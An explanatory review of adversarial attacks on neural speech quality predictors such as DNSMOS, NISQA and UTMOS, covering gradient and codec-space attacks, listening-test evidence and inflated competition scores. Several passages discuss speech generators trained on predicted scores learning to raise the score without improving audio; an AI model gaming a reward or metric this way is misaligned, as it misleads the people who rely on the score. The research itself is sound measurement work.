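# Adversarial attacks on neural predictors of speech quality

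## What speech quality predictors do and what it means to exploit one

A speech quality predictor is a neural network that estimates the score human listeners would give a speech recording. Speech engineers use predictors because listening tests are slow and expensive, and the research most often covers DNSMOS, NISQA, SSL-MOS and UTMOS. An adversarial attack on a predictor is a deliberate search for audio whose predicted score diverges from listeners' opinion. Researchers have attacked all four predictors, with some attacks far more successful than others. A speech generator trained on predicted scores can also produce this kind of audio unintentionally.

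### Listening tests and the mean opinion score

The score is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating listeners give a recording, usually on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telephone standards, publishes the usual procedures for collecting these ratings. Recommendation P.800 covers laboratory tests, P.808 covers tests with crowds of online workers, and P.835 covers tests of software that removes noise. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) explains that P.835 listeners focus on the speech, the background and the overall quality in turn, and rate each.

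The separate ratings matter because a noise remover can clean up the background while damaging the voice. *DNSMOS P.835* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2021) reproduces results from a noise-removal competition in which the baseline system raised the background rating by 1.28 points and the overall rating by 0.30, but lowered the speech rating by 0.54.

A MOS is less precise than its decimal places suggest. Reddy and colleagues found that scores from two P.835 tests of the same clips correlated at only about 0.7 to 0.8, although averages over many clips from the same system correlated above 0.9. Scores also depend on which other systems are in the test. *MOS-Bench* (Huang, Cooper and Toda, 2024), a study built on a large collection of listening-test data, cites an earlier finding that a text-to-speech system scored lower when better systems appeared in the same test. So a 3.8 from one test may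 not represent the same quality as a 3.8 from another, and a predictor's scores follow the scale of the tests that supplied its training ratings.

### Scoring without a clean original

The older automatic measures compare a recording with its clean original. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) adds up the audible differences between the two and converts the total into a score on roughly the MOS scale, with a maximum of about 4.5. ESTOI (extended short-time objective intelligibility) compares the two signals over short stretches of time to estimate how intelligible the speech is. SI-SDR (scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio) is the ratio, in decibels, of the part of the signal that matches the original to the part that does not, and it is unaffected by the recording's overall volume. *DriftSE* (2026), a paper on speech enhancement, notes that all three measures need the two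 recordings to line up in time.

Often there is no clean original to compare a recording with. When someone phones from a busy street, for example, the only recording includes the traffic noise. With synthetic speech, the difficulty is that a sentence has many correct readings, so a synthesiser that pauses a little later than the human speaker has not made a mistake. Cooper (2025) calls this the one-to-many problem in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*. *UniPASE* (2026) warns that PESQ and ESTOI, which both compare a recording with an original, respond to imperceptible changes in the signal and may be unreliable for systems that generate speech afresh.

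A reference-free predictor avoids all this because it takes only the recording as input. The drawback is that the network can check the recording only against what it learned from its training ratings.

### The four predictors

Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2020) designed Microsoft's DNSMOS to evaluate noise suppressors. The first version gave a single overall score. The 2021 version gives separate scores for speech, background and overall quality, following the P.835 procedure. Its input is a nine-second clip in the form of a log power spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the grid much as an image recogniser does, turns the grid into scores. It was trained on about 30,000 clips (75 hours), largely the output of noise suppressors, typically with about five ratings each. On unseen clips,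 the overall score correlated with human ratings at 0.98 when Reddy and colleagues averaged by suppressor, and at 0.82 for individual clips. They did not normalise the input, because listeners mark down quiet recordings and they wanted the score to reflect that, so a change in volume alone can legitimately change a DNSMOS score.

Mittag, Naderi and colleagues (2021) designed *NISQA* for telephone and internet calls. Their network also starts from a spectrogram, with frequency bands spaced roughly as in human hearing, and cuts it into overlapping segments of 150 milliseconds. A convolutional network summarises each segment. A self-attention layer then relates the segments to one another, and a pooling layer learns how much weight to give each one, since a bad moment in a call lowers a listener's opinion by more than its length would suggest. NISQA returns an overall MOS and four further scores: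 noisiness, coloration (an unnatural tone), discontinuity (gaps and dropouts) and loudness. The training data contained 72,903 files from 59 datasets.

SSL-MOS is the simplest design of the four. Cooper, Huang and colleagues built it from wav2vec 2.0, a network that had already learned general features of speech from large amounts of unrated audio (*Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks*, 2021). This is self-supervised learning, the "SSL" in the name. They fed the network the raw waveform, averaged its output over the recording, and added one linear layer to produce a MOS. They then trained the resulting model on BVCC, a listening test with eight ratings for each of 7,106 English samples from 187 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems.

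UTMOS has the same starting point and, for English, the same ratings. Saeki, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *UTMOS*, entered it in the VoiceMOS Challenge 2022, a competition in predicting MOS, where it came top on several measures. A recurrent layer on top of wav2vec 2.0 lets the network score each short frame in the light of its neighbours, and the average of the frame scores is the prediction. Training also compares recordings in pairs. If two recordings have true scores s₁ and s₂ and predicted scores ŝ₁ and ŝ₂, the pair adds this penalty:

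max(0, |(s₁ − s₂) − (ŝ₁ − ŝ₂)| − α)

The penalty is zero if the predicted gap between the recordings is within a margin α of the true gap. Beyond that margin, it grows with the error, most of all when the prediction reverses the recordings' order. The competition entry combined as many as 17 such networks with dozens of simpler regression models. According to *SAMOS* (2024), the widely used version is a single network without the component that used a phonetic transcript. An attacker who downloads "UTMOS" therefore usually gets a simpler system than the winning entry.

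### What a higher score is worth

The most visible use of speech quality predictors is in published comparisons, where a paper lists its new system's predicted MOS beside those of rival systems. *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) traces this practice from speech synthesis, where it is most direct, into speech enhancement, audio coding and spoken dialogue. Competition organisers use predictors similarly. The URGENT 2025 Challenge for speech enhancement includes DNSMOS, UTMOS and NISQA in its metric set, which *UniPASE* adopts.

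Predictors also have less visible uses. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) lists filtering training corpora and choosing checkpoints (the saved versions of a model from which engineers pick the one to keep). *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement* (2026) tests UTMOS and DNSMOS as filters for speech data. Some systems use a predictor while they run. One described in *From Evaluation to Optimization* (Tsao, 2025) passes a noisy recording through several specialised enhancement models and keeps the output with the highest predicted quality. Developers now also use predictors as training objectives and as rewards for speech generators.

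These uses differ in how strongly they optimise for the score. Running a finished system once and reporting the score involves almost no optimisation. Picking the best of fifty checkpoints is a mild form of selection, and a training run that adjusts a generator thousands of times to raise the score is a much more extensive search. Alavi and Williamson complain that people choose a predictor for its published correlation with human ratings, because others have used it, or because a toolkit includes it, and that none of this indicates how much an optimiser could raise the score without improving the audio. That seems right, because the correlation is measured on ordinary recordings, and optimising for the score does not keep the audio similar to them.

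### Three directions of attack

Huang and Toda describe the problem using a plane whose axes are perceived quality and predicted quality. An ideal predictor would place every recording on the diagonal, with bad speech at the bottom left and good speech at the top right. An attack moves a recording off the diagonal, and there are three useful ways to do this.

| Attack | Perceived quality | Predicted score |
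|---|---|---|
| Score-raising | unchanged or worse | rises |
| Score-preserving | falls | stays high |
| Quality-preserving | unchanged | falls |

Huang and Toda study the second and third. They start from clean recordings, which they treat as a 5 on both axes, so the score cannot rise. A score-preserving attack ruins the speech while the predictor still rates it as clean, and a quality-preserving attack lowers the score while the speech sounds as good as before. Someone could use a quality-preserving attack to make a rival's recordings rank low or drop out of a filtered corpus.

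Alavi and Williamson study attacks that raise the predicted score. They point out that when this score is a generator's reward, raising it increases the reward, while keeping it the same earns nothing extra. They call the result a hack when the perturbation (the attacker's change to the signal) raises the score and at least one independent measure gets worse. Score-raising attacks are more relevant to concerns about training. A score-preserving attack still proves that terrible audio with an excellent score exists, but it doesn't show whether a generator would ever learn to produce such audio.

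Attackers also differ in their access to the predictor. All four predictors are differentiable, so an attacker with the network's weights (white-box access) can compute gradients, which measure how the score would respond to a small change in each input number, and use them to choose the direction of each step. A black-box attacker submits audio, reads the returned score and works by trial and error. The code for NISQA, SSL-MOS and UTMOS is public. Reddy and colleagues released the three-score DNSMOS as an online service, and a service that returns only scores allows only black-box attacks. Such a service is still vulnerable, because reinforcement learning can work from the scores alone.

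An attacker can change the waveform directly or work inside a neural codec, a network such as EnCodec or DAC that compresses audio into a compact latent representation and decodes it back into sound. Many recent text-to-speech systems generate speech through such a codec, so perturbing the latent representation produces changes closer to the flaws these systems might produce on their own.

### Why a changed score proves little by itself

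Suppose someone adds faint noise to a recording of "close the door" and a speech recogniser transcribes it as "open the door". The attack has clearly worked, because anyone can listen to the recording and confirm that the words haven't changed.

Speech quality offers no such fixed reference point, as Huang and Toda stress. A little hiss doesn't change the words, but it is a defect, so a predictor that takes off half a point for it may be correct. When they added random noise of increasing strength, PESQ and UTMOS scores fell together, which is how a sound predictor should behave. An attacker therefore has to establish how both the score and the quality changed, and the change in quality is much harder to establish.

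Listeners are the proper judges of speech quality, but nobody can run a listening test at every step of an optimisation, and individual ratings are so noisy that detecting a small change takes many listeners. Researchers therefore use computed measures as stand-ins. Huang and Toda screened their attacks with PESQ and then played representative samples to listeners. They avoided DNSMOS and NISQA because another neural predictor might be fragile in the same way. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test and relied on a set of measures that includes ESTOI, SI-SDR and the errors a speech recogniser makes on the attacked audio.

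PESQ and ESTOI react to differences that nobody hears, so a high score is stronger evidence than a drop. If PESQ stays high, the speech very likely still sounds fine, which is what a quality-preserving attack needs to show. A drop in PESQ may mean that the speech got worse or only that it changed. A score-raising or score-preserving attack is therefore less convincing when its evidence is a modest drop in PESQ than when listeners have confirmed that the speech sounds worse.

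### Errors on unfamiliar speech

Predictors also go wrong with no attacker in sight. On held-out recordings from BVCC, the listening test that supplied its training data, the best versions of SSL-MOS reached a rank correlation with listeners of about 0.87. Huang and colleagues trained a version on the same data and tried it on 17 test sets, which included other languages, singing and noisy phone calls. The average rank correlation was 0.598, and the typical error was about a full point on the five-point scale. Training on eight datasets at once raised the correlation to 0.692 and brought the error down to roughly two thirds of a point. (Cooper's review warns that biases between listening tests make it impossible to merge their data. Here merging helped anyway, though it left plenty of error behind.)

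Predictors also make errors when comparing systems. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (2026) measured how often six predictors match listeners' judgments of which of two speech enhancement systems is better, or whether the two are comparable. Even the best combination of predictors, chosen in hindsight, was wrong in about 17% of cases.

Some of these errors follow a pattern. In *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026), three linguists annotated 860 synthetic utterances, many with planted mistakes such as a wrong sound, stress on the wrong syllable or a pause in the wrong place. The four predictors tested, including NISQA, responded more to flaws in the acoustic signal than to these linguistic mistakes, which people hear at once. *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor* (2026) found that, on conversations, scores from NISQA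 and from UTMOSv2, the successor to UTMOS, correlated negatively with human ratings of naturalness. The paper's explanation is that the predictors gave higher scores to formal-sounding speech, while listeners preferred chatty speech.

A recording with a mispronounced word and a high score shows the same mismatch between quality and score as a successful score-preserving attack. Huang and Toda separate such naturally occurring failures from samples that an attacker engineers. Ordinary errors fall partly on both sides of the true score, so some of them cancel when a researcher averages over many clips, which is one reason DNSMOS performs better by system than by clip. An attacker's search selects only errors in the desired direction, so averaging over even a thousand attacked clips does not remove the bias. The distinction can blur when an engineer keeps the best-scoring of fifty checkpoints.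 This is a small, unintentional search, and part of the winning checkpoint's margin is probably predictor error.

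## Small changes to the waveform

### How tiny changes add up

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, one for each sample of the sound wave, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. Three seconds of speech at 16 kHz (16,000 samples per second) come to 48,000 numbers. Write gᵢ for the gradient at sample i (how fast the predicted score changes as that sample moves), and dᵢ for the change a white-box attacker makes there. For small changes,

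change in score ≈ g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

Suppose the attacker may move no sample by more than e. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves every sample by the full e, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the terms then push the same way, and the score rises by about

e × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

With e = 0.002 and 48,000 samples, the change in predicted score is 96 times the mean absolute gradient, so a mean of about 0.0104 per sample is enough to move the score by one MOS point. Each sample contributes about 0.00002 of a point on average.

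Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel. If every gradient had the size just given and the attacker chose each direction at random, the score would typically move by about 0.005, some 200 times less than in the planned attack. A predictor that barely reacts to faint random noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

The argument comes from image recognition, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why changes too small to see could flip a classifier's answer. In their simplest version, the effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that a network with more inputs usually starts with a smaller weight on each. They proved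 that, for many common network designs before training, the effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. In their experiments, the dependence on the number of inputs persisted after training.

A longer recording is not necessarily easier to attack. SSL-MOS averages its output over time, so doubling a clip's length should roughly halve the gradient at each sample and leave the sum across samples about the same.

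The formula is exact only for infinitely small changes, and researchers disagree about how well it describes real attacks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is close to linear around a given input, and found significantly more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that the first-order prediction matched the damage they measured on image classifiers. Both findings can be true because a function can bend many times along a path without its average slope changing much. An attacker can avoid relying on the approximation by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

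### The 2022 attack on DNSMOS

Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022), in *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*, attacked the three-score version of DNSMOS. They had the network's weights, so this was a white-box attack. For a recording x and a set of target scores y, they searched for a perturbation δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₁ + 10 × ‖f(x + δ) − y‖₁

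F is the short-time Fourier transform, which gives the frequency content of successive short windows of sound, and f gives the three DNSMOS scores. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. The first term keeps the spectrum of the altered recording close to that of the original, and the second pulls the scores towards the target. The weight of 10 favours reaching the target.

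Lin and colleagues capped the size of the change by writing the perturbation as δ = 0.03 × tanh(z) and searching over z. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so z can take any value without changing any sample by more than 0.03. They normalised the recordings first. For a recording that peaks at 1, the cap is 20 × log₁₀(0.03), or about −30 dB relative to the speech peak.

This way of measuring a perturbation goes back to *Audio Adversarial Examples*, in which Carlini and Wagner (2018) made a speech recogniser transcribe recordings as any phrase they chose. Their perturbations averaged −31 dB, which they compared to the difference in level between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They conceded that the measure may be imperfect. It compares only the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording, so a single click and a continuous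 hiss can get the same figure, and a hiss that loud speech covers may still be audible in the pauses.

Lin and colleagues chose targets as far from the original scores as possible: 5 for any score up to 3, and 1 for anything higher. In their printed example, a perturbation of −36 dB lowered a recording's scores from 4.06 for speech, 4.16 for background and 3.73 overall to about 1 on all three. The perturbation's energy lay mostly under the speech. The GitHub user hsinyilin19 maintains a demo page with the same title as the paper, which has nine clips from three speech datasets, including this recording.

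| Clip | Before (speech, background, overall) | After |
|---|---|---|
| DNS Challenge, sample 2 | 4.06, 4.16, 3.73 | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 |
| DNS Challenge, sample 3 | 2.37, 2.50, 1.83 | 4.89, 4.97, 4.69 |
| TIMIT, sample 1 | 1.06, 1.05, 1.00 | 5.00, 4.24, 4.35 |
| TIMIT, sample 2 | 3.85, 1.82, 2.22 | 4.06, 5.00, 4.17 |
| VCTK-DEMAND, sample 1 | 1.03, 1.05, 0.98 | 4.01, 3.27, 3.23 |

The second row matters most for anyone who uses DNSMOS to reward or select systems. In it, a noisy recording's overall score rose from poor to nearly the top of the scale. The loud background noise was still there, because a perturbation of at most 0.03 is far too quiet to cancel it.

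The attack doesn't always reach its target. The VCTK-DEMAND clip gained more than two points overall but stopped well short of 5. Under the paper's rule, the second TIMIT clip's speech score should have fallen to 1 while its other two scores rose to 5, but all three rose. DNSMOS may have learned from its training ratings that damaged speech and excellent overall quality don't occur together, which would make that combination hard to produce. Nine selected clips can't establish how often the attack works, but they show that it can both raise and lower scores.

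### Whether people could hear the difference

Lin and colleagues tested their perturbations on 35 participants. Each heard 30 pairs of clips and judged whether the two clips in each pair were identical. In 21 pairs one clip carried a perturbation, and in the other nine both clips were the same. Participants could replay the audio as often as they liked. Each gave between 8 and 17 correct answers. Random guessing would average 15, and a score of 17 is well within chance (z = 0.73, a one-tailed p-value of 23%). Lin and colleagues concluded that the participants very likely could not tell the difference.

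Random guessing is the wrong baseline, because a person who hears no difference will naturally answer "identical" every time. That earns 9 correct answers, whereas random guessing earns 15 on average. A participant who heard the perturbation in eight of the 21 altered pairs, and answered "identical" to everything else, would score 17, which is consistent with random guessing. Significance at the 5% level takes 20 correct answers, so a participant could hear as many as ten of the perturbations and still fall short.

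If all 35 participants had guessed, the chance of nobody scoring above 17 would be about one in a thousand, so the scores don't look random either. Participants evidently tended to answer "identical", as people do when they hear little or no difference.

The counts for each pair are better evidence. At most 10 of the 35 participants reported a difference for any pair. Two pairs reached 10, and one of those consisted of the same clip twice, so no altered pair drew more reports than that identical pair. Comparing the average rate of reported differences on altered pairs with the rate on identical pairs would settle the matter, but the paper's chart puts all 30 pairs together.

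In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) asked listeners whether pairs of clips were identical. As a baseline, listeners who heard the same clip twice called the pair identical 85% of the time. The figure was 24% when one clip had been attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method, so most people heard the perturbation even though it was small in decibels. Qin and colleagues then placed their own perturbations where louder sounds at nearby frequencies would cover them, an effect known as auditory masking, and the figure rose to 76%, slightly below the baseline.

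In Lin and colleagues' test, at least 71% of participants called each altered pair identical. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but this result is much closer to the one for Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations than to the one for their easily heard ones. It suggests that most people did not notice most of the changes. Showing that nobody could hear them would require a more sensitive test. Decades earlier, Leventhal, a psychologist at the University of Manitoba, had warned audio engineers that listening tests can carry a large risk of wrongly concluding that audible differences are inaudible.

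The attack reveals a flaw in DNSMOS even if the change isn't perfectly inaudible. A trace of hiss might justify a slightly lower score, but the score fell from 3.73 to 1.00, the bottom of the scale, for a change that most listeners miss. Lin and colleagues also retrained DNSMOS on attacked clips, which made it more resistant.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to carry out the many-small-steps attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of a network's robustness. An attacker who wants to raise a predicted score proceeds as follows:

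1. Start from the original recording, or from a random point within the size limit e.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every sample.
3. Move each sample by a small fixed step α, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Wherever a sample has moved more than e from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 with the altered recording.

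In symbols, one round is

x_new = clip(x_old + α × sign(gradient), x − e, x + e)

where x is the original recording. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so a sample with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, exactly as the first-order argument recommends. Goodfellow and colleagues' original attack was a single such step of the full size e.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on image classifiers from as many as 100,000 random starting points per image. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and its final values were similar across starting points. They concluded that attacks using only gradients are unlikely to do much better than PGD, although a rare input with a much higher loss could still exist. An attacker therefore doesn't need to search for a good starting point, which saves computation.

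Alavi and Williamson applied PGD to SSL-MOS, with 50 steps and a limit of 0.002 per sample, one fifteenth of the cap in the DNSMOS attack. Against the undefended predictor it succeeded on 99.9% of utterances, averaged over three copies trained from different random seeds. (It also succeeded on most utterances against every retrained version they tried.)

The attack counts as a hack only if it raises the predicted score by more than 0.3 MOS and worsens at least one independent measure by more than a set margin, such as 0.02 for ESTOI or 1 dB for SI-SDR. The independent measures also include SpeechBERTScore, which compares the features a speech network extracts from two recordings.

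Attacks on the waveform meet the second condition almost automatically. Alavi and Williamson compare the attacked recording with the original input. The original input matches itself perfectly, so its SI-SDR is infinite in principle, and any perturbation lowers it by more than 1 dB. They acknowledge that this choice of reference means their success rates for waveform attacks can't be compared with those for other kinds of attack.

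In practice, the 99.9% is the share of utterances on which PGD raised the score by more than 0.3. By the first-order formula, a three-second clip needs a mean absolute gradient of only about 0.003 to gain that much. The result shows how strikingly sensitive the predictor is, but it doesn't establish that the speech sounded worse, or even that it sounded no better.

### Higher scores, no better sound

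Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, ran a similar attack and played the results to listeners. They started from the output of seven speech enhancement systems from the URGENT 2026 Challenge and tried to raise four predicted scores at once: DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ, another reference-free predictor. They allowed that this might improve the speech. Four predictors with different designs and training data might be harder to fool together than one, so audio that scores well on all four could plausibly be better.

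Their method minimises

(1 − λ) × D − λ × (mean of the four predicted scores)

where D is the distance between the altered and the enhanced signal, measured on both waveform and spectrum. There is no hard limit on any sample. A larger λ puts more weight on the scores and tolerates a larger change. Each utterance took 500 gradient steps.

All four scores rose for all seven systems. For the system "baird", the gentler setting (λ = 0.005) raised the average DNSMOS from 2.96 to 3.45 and NISQA from 3.11 to 4.42, while UTMOS and SCOREQ each rose by 0.14. PESQ fell by 0.01. With λ = 0.05, the average NISQA score reached 5.10, which is above the top of the scale it is supposed to predict. The score from a fifth predictor, which the optimisation did not target, hardly changed.

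Ochiai and colleagues ran a MUSHRA listening test, in which people hear all versions of a sentence side by side and rate each from 0 to 100. This makes small differences easier to detect than separate ratings do. The final analysis used ratings of ten utterances by eleven listeners, all of whom worked on speech processing. On average, they rated none of the three optimised conditions higher than the unaltered version, and the differences were small and not statistically significant.

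A difference can be non-significant because the test was too small, so Ochiai and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. It ruled out changes of more than 1.8, 4.3 and 2.2 points in either direction for the three conditions. The 1.8-point limit is for "baird" at the gentler setting, the condition that gained 1.31 points on NISQA. By comparison, the listeners rated the unaltered outputs of two competing systems 8.5 points apart, so they could hear a difference of ordinary size.

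This is much stronger evidence than a failure to beat chance. Its main weakness is that it comes from only ten utterances. Ochiai and colleagues averaged over them before testing, so the bounds account for variation between listeners but not between sentences. Still, the result fills much of the gap that the PGD experiment left. Gradient steps on a waveform can raise several predicted scores substantially without any benefit that careful listeners notice.

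### Effects on competitions

The URGENT ranking averages a system's rank across four categories of measure, and the four attacked predictors make up one category. When Ochiai and colleagues replaced the scores of the system "baird" with those of its altered output, it climbed from ninth to second in that category. It rose only from third to second overall, because the other categories barely changed. Another system, Ali-Universal-SE, rose from fifth to third overall. The attack requires neither the clean originals nor access to the enhancement system, so any entrant who knows which predictors the organisers will use could apply it as a last step before submitting.

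A similar case comes from the REAL-TSE Challenge, a competition in extracting one person's voice from recordings of real conversations. Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission*, describe an entry from Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory that won one of the two tracks. They had noticed that DNSMOS was easy to over-optimise, and attacked it to find out how far they could raise its scores. According to Ochiai and colleagues, the attack raised DNSMOS on the laboratory's own submission from 2.83 to 4.18 without increasing errors in transcription or in detecting when the target speaker was talking. A competition that combined DNSMOS with those two checks would therefore not have caught the manipulation.

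*SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (2026) reports that the challenge's organisers had planned to rank perceptual quality by the overall score of the three-score DNSMOS. After the deadline, listening tests and a reliability analysis showed that this score suffered from over-optimisation, so the organisers ranked the systems by the older single-score DNSMOS, which entrants did not appear to have targeted. Over-optimisation can also come from training and need not involve an attack on finished audio.

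## Attacks through a vocoder or codec

A waveform attack usually leaves faint noise, because the attacker can change each sample independently and has no reason to produce anything speech-like. An attack through a trained decoder is more likely to leave odd-sounding speech, which is closer to the mistakes a speech generator makes. In June 2026, Huang and Toda attacked UTMOS both ways, searching the waveform directly and also searching the inputs of two widely used decoders, HiFi-GAN and EnCodec.

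### The two objectives

Write x₀ for a clean recording, x for the altered version, f for the quality that listeners perceive and g for the UTMOS score. The score-preserving attack looks for the x that minimises

−|f(x) − f(x₀)| + λ × |g(x) − g(x₀)|

The first term rewards damage, since the sum shrinks as perceived quality moves away from that of the original. The second term is a penalty for any change in the predicted score. The quality-preserving attack swaps the two roles:

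−|g(x) − g(x₀)| + λ × |f(x) − f(x₀)|

If the penalty weight λ is too large, the search stays very close to the original recording. If it is too small, the score-preserving attack ruins the speech, but the score falls too. Carlini and Wagner had used this kind of soft penalty against image classifiers. PGD and the DNSMOS attack both cap the change to each sample, whereas Huang and Toda's method does not limit the size of the change.

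Listeners can't rate every step of the search, so Huang and Toda replaced the difference in perceived quality with ‖x − x₀‖, the straight-line distance between the altered and original versions in whichever space they were searching. This is a crude substitute, because multiplying every sample of a waveform by −1 moves it far from the original without changing how it sounds, while adding a faint hiss moves it very little but is easy to hear. The search optimises distance, so the effect on quality has to be checked afterwards.

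At the start, x equals x₀, so every difference is zero and the gradient gives no direction. They shifted the penalty's target by 0.0001 so that the search could begin.

### Three places to search

The first search space is the raw waveform, as in the previous section.

The second is the mel spectrogram, which NISQA takes as its input. It leaves out phase (the position of each frequency component within its cycle), so the attack uses HiFi-GAN, a vocoder network, to fill in the missing detail and produce audio. At each step, HiFi-GAN turns the altered spectrogram into a waveform, UTMOS scores the waveform, and the gradient passes back through both networks to the spectrogram. Huang and Toda used a HiFi-GAN trained on LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook recordings. They reasoned that a vocoder trained on clean speech might turn even a heavily altered spectrogram into clean speech.

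The third is the latent space of EnCodec. The version that handles 24 kHz audio represents each second of sound as 75 vectors of 128 numbers. To compress them, it replaces each vector with a sum of entries from several learned codebooks. The first codebook supplies the entry nearest to the vector, the second supplies the entry nearest to whatever remains, and so on. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) explains why this step blocks an ordinary gradient attack: a tiny change to a vector almost never changes which entry is nearest, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and Toda got round the problem by altering the decoder's input and sending the gradient back through the decoder alone. (Alavi and Williamson also search EnCodec latents, but with only the returned scores to go on.)

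EnCodec's training audio included noisy speech, music and other sounds, so its decoder can produce a wider range of audio than HiFi-GAN can. Huang and Toda expected a search through EnCodec to stay less close to speech than one through HiFi-GAN, but closer than an unconstrained search over the raw waveform.

Each latent vector affects hundreds of neighbouring samples together, in patterns the decoder learned from real audio, so an attack through the decoder mostly cannot produce the sample-by-sample patterns that PGD uses. But a modest change to the latents can alter the waveform a great deal, for example by shifting the fine timing of a vowel, while the speech still sounds fairly natural. This could help an attacker who wants to preserve quality.

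### Ruined speech with a high score

Huang and Toda took one recording from each of 30 speakers in LibriSpeech, another collection of audiobook readings. Each recording lasted three to five seconds and had a UTMOS score between 4 and 5. Every attack ran for 50 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each number it changes.

In all three spaces, random noise lowered both PESQ and UTMOS, while the score-preserving search found audio with low PESQ and high UTMOS. Changing λ made little difference on the waveform, but in the two decoder spaces, lowering it reduced PESQ further and also reduced UTMOS. Huang and Toda set no threshold for success, so there is no success rate to compare with those of other attacks.

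They also traced the search on a single recording with λ = 1. In both decoder spaces, PESQ fell gradually while UTMOS stayed level. In the waveform search, both scores collapsed after one step, and the recording contained strong white noise. Over the remaining steps, the search made small adjustments to the noise until UTMOS was high again, while PESQ stayed low.

Huang and Toda hypothesise, but did not test, that the decoders keep the search near speech, whereas a waveform search can leave it immediately. The optimiser probably also explains part of the collapse. On its first step, Adam moves each number by roughly the learning rate, almost regardless of the gradient's size. Huang and Toda set the learning rate for waveforms to 0.01, five times the maximum total change that Alavi and Williamson's PGD attack could make to a sample. In Huang and Toda's baseline, random noise with an amplitude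 of 0.01 lowered PESQ to 1.32. A smaller first step might have avoided the collapse altogether.

UTMOS correctly gave the noisy recording a very low score, but the search then raised the score again by rearranging the noise. The objective did not reward removing the noise, and its distance term rewarded keeping it. While the score was recovering, the search was in effect a score-raising attack on bad audio, although the published path covers only one recording.

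Huang and Toda judged the score-preserving samples with PESQ and their own listening, and found severe degradation. They used a listening panel only for the other attack, where the outcome was less obvious. That is a reasonable choice, since speech under heavy white noise is clearly degraded.

PESQ alone would be weaker evidence in the decoder spaces, because it can misjudge speech from neural decoders. Two listening studies differ on how closely it matches listeners' ratings. *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, 2025) tested clean speech from six neural codecs and vocoders, including EnCodec. PESQ correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.68 for DNSMOS and 0.56 for NISQA. *Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs* (Mack, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2025) covered 17 codec conditions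 with 100 recordings each and found a correlation of only 0.73 for PESQ. PESQ gave nearly the same score to some codecs that listeners rated about 35 points apart on a 100-point scale.

UTMOS did better than PESQ in Mack and colleagues' test, with a correlation of 0.82. So when PESQ is low and UTMOS is high on unattacked codec speech, the UTMOS score may well be the more accurate one. This is less likely under attack, because the attack searches specifically for UTMOS's mistakes. Even then, the disagreement between the two scores can't show how bad the speech sounds.

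HiFi-GAN can lower PESQ substantially with little audible change. In *Toward Complex-Valued Neural Networks for Waveform Generation*, Oh, Cho and colleagues (2026) passed unaltered LibriTTS recordings through it. The output had a PESQ of only 2.94, but listeners rated it 4.00, against 4.08 for the originals. A PESQ of about 3 in the mel-spectrogram space may therefore mean almost no audible damage, and only values well below that suggest that an attack had an effect. For the score-preserving samples from this space, Huang and Toda's own listening is better evidence than the drop in PESQ from 4.5.

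### Lower scores with less damage

The quality-preserving attack was much harder. Huang and Toda measured its success by subtracting the UTMOS score from PESQ. A perfect attack would leave PESQ at 4.5 and push UTMOS down to 1.0, a gap of 3.5. The best setting in each space gave these averages:

| Search space | λ | PESQ | UTMOS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 10⁶ | 2.20 | 1.48 | 0.72 |
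| Mel spectrogram and HiFi-GAN | 10⁴ | 2.26 | 1.33 | 0.93 |
| EnCodec latents | 10⁵ | 3.12 | 1.32 | 1.80 |

The EnCodec attack got about halfway to the ideal. The values of λ aren't comparable between rows, because a given distance means something different in each space.

The waveform search again ruined the recording on its first step at every value of λ. With a small λ, the recording never recovered. With a large λ, PESQ rose again, but so did UTMOS, which closed most of the gap the search was meant to create between them. Searches in the decoder spaces did not begin by ruining the recording, and λ mainly controlled how far the quality fell.

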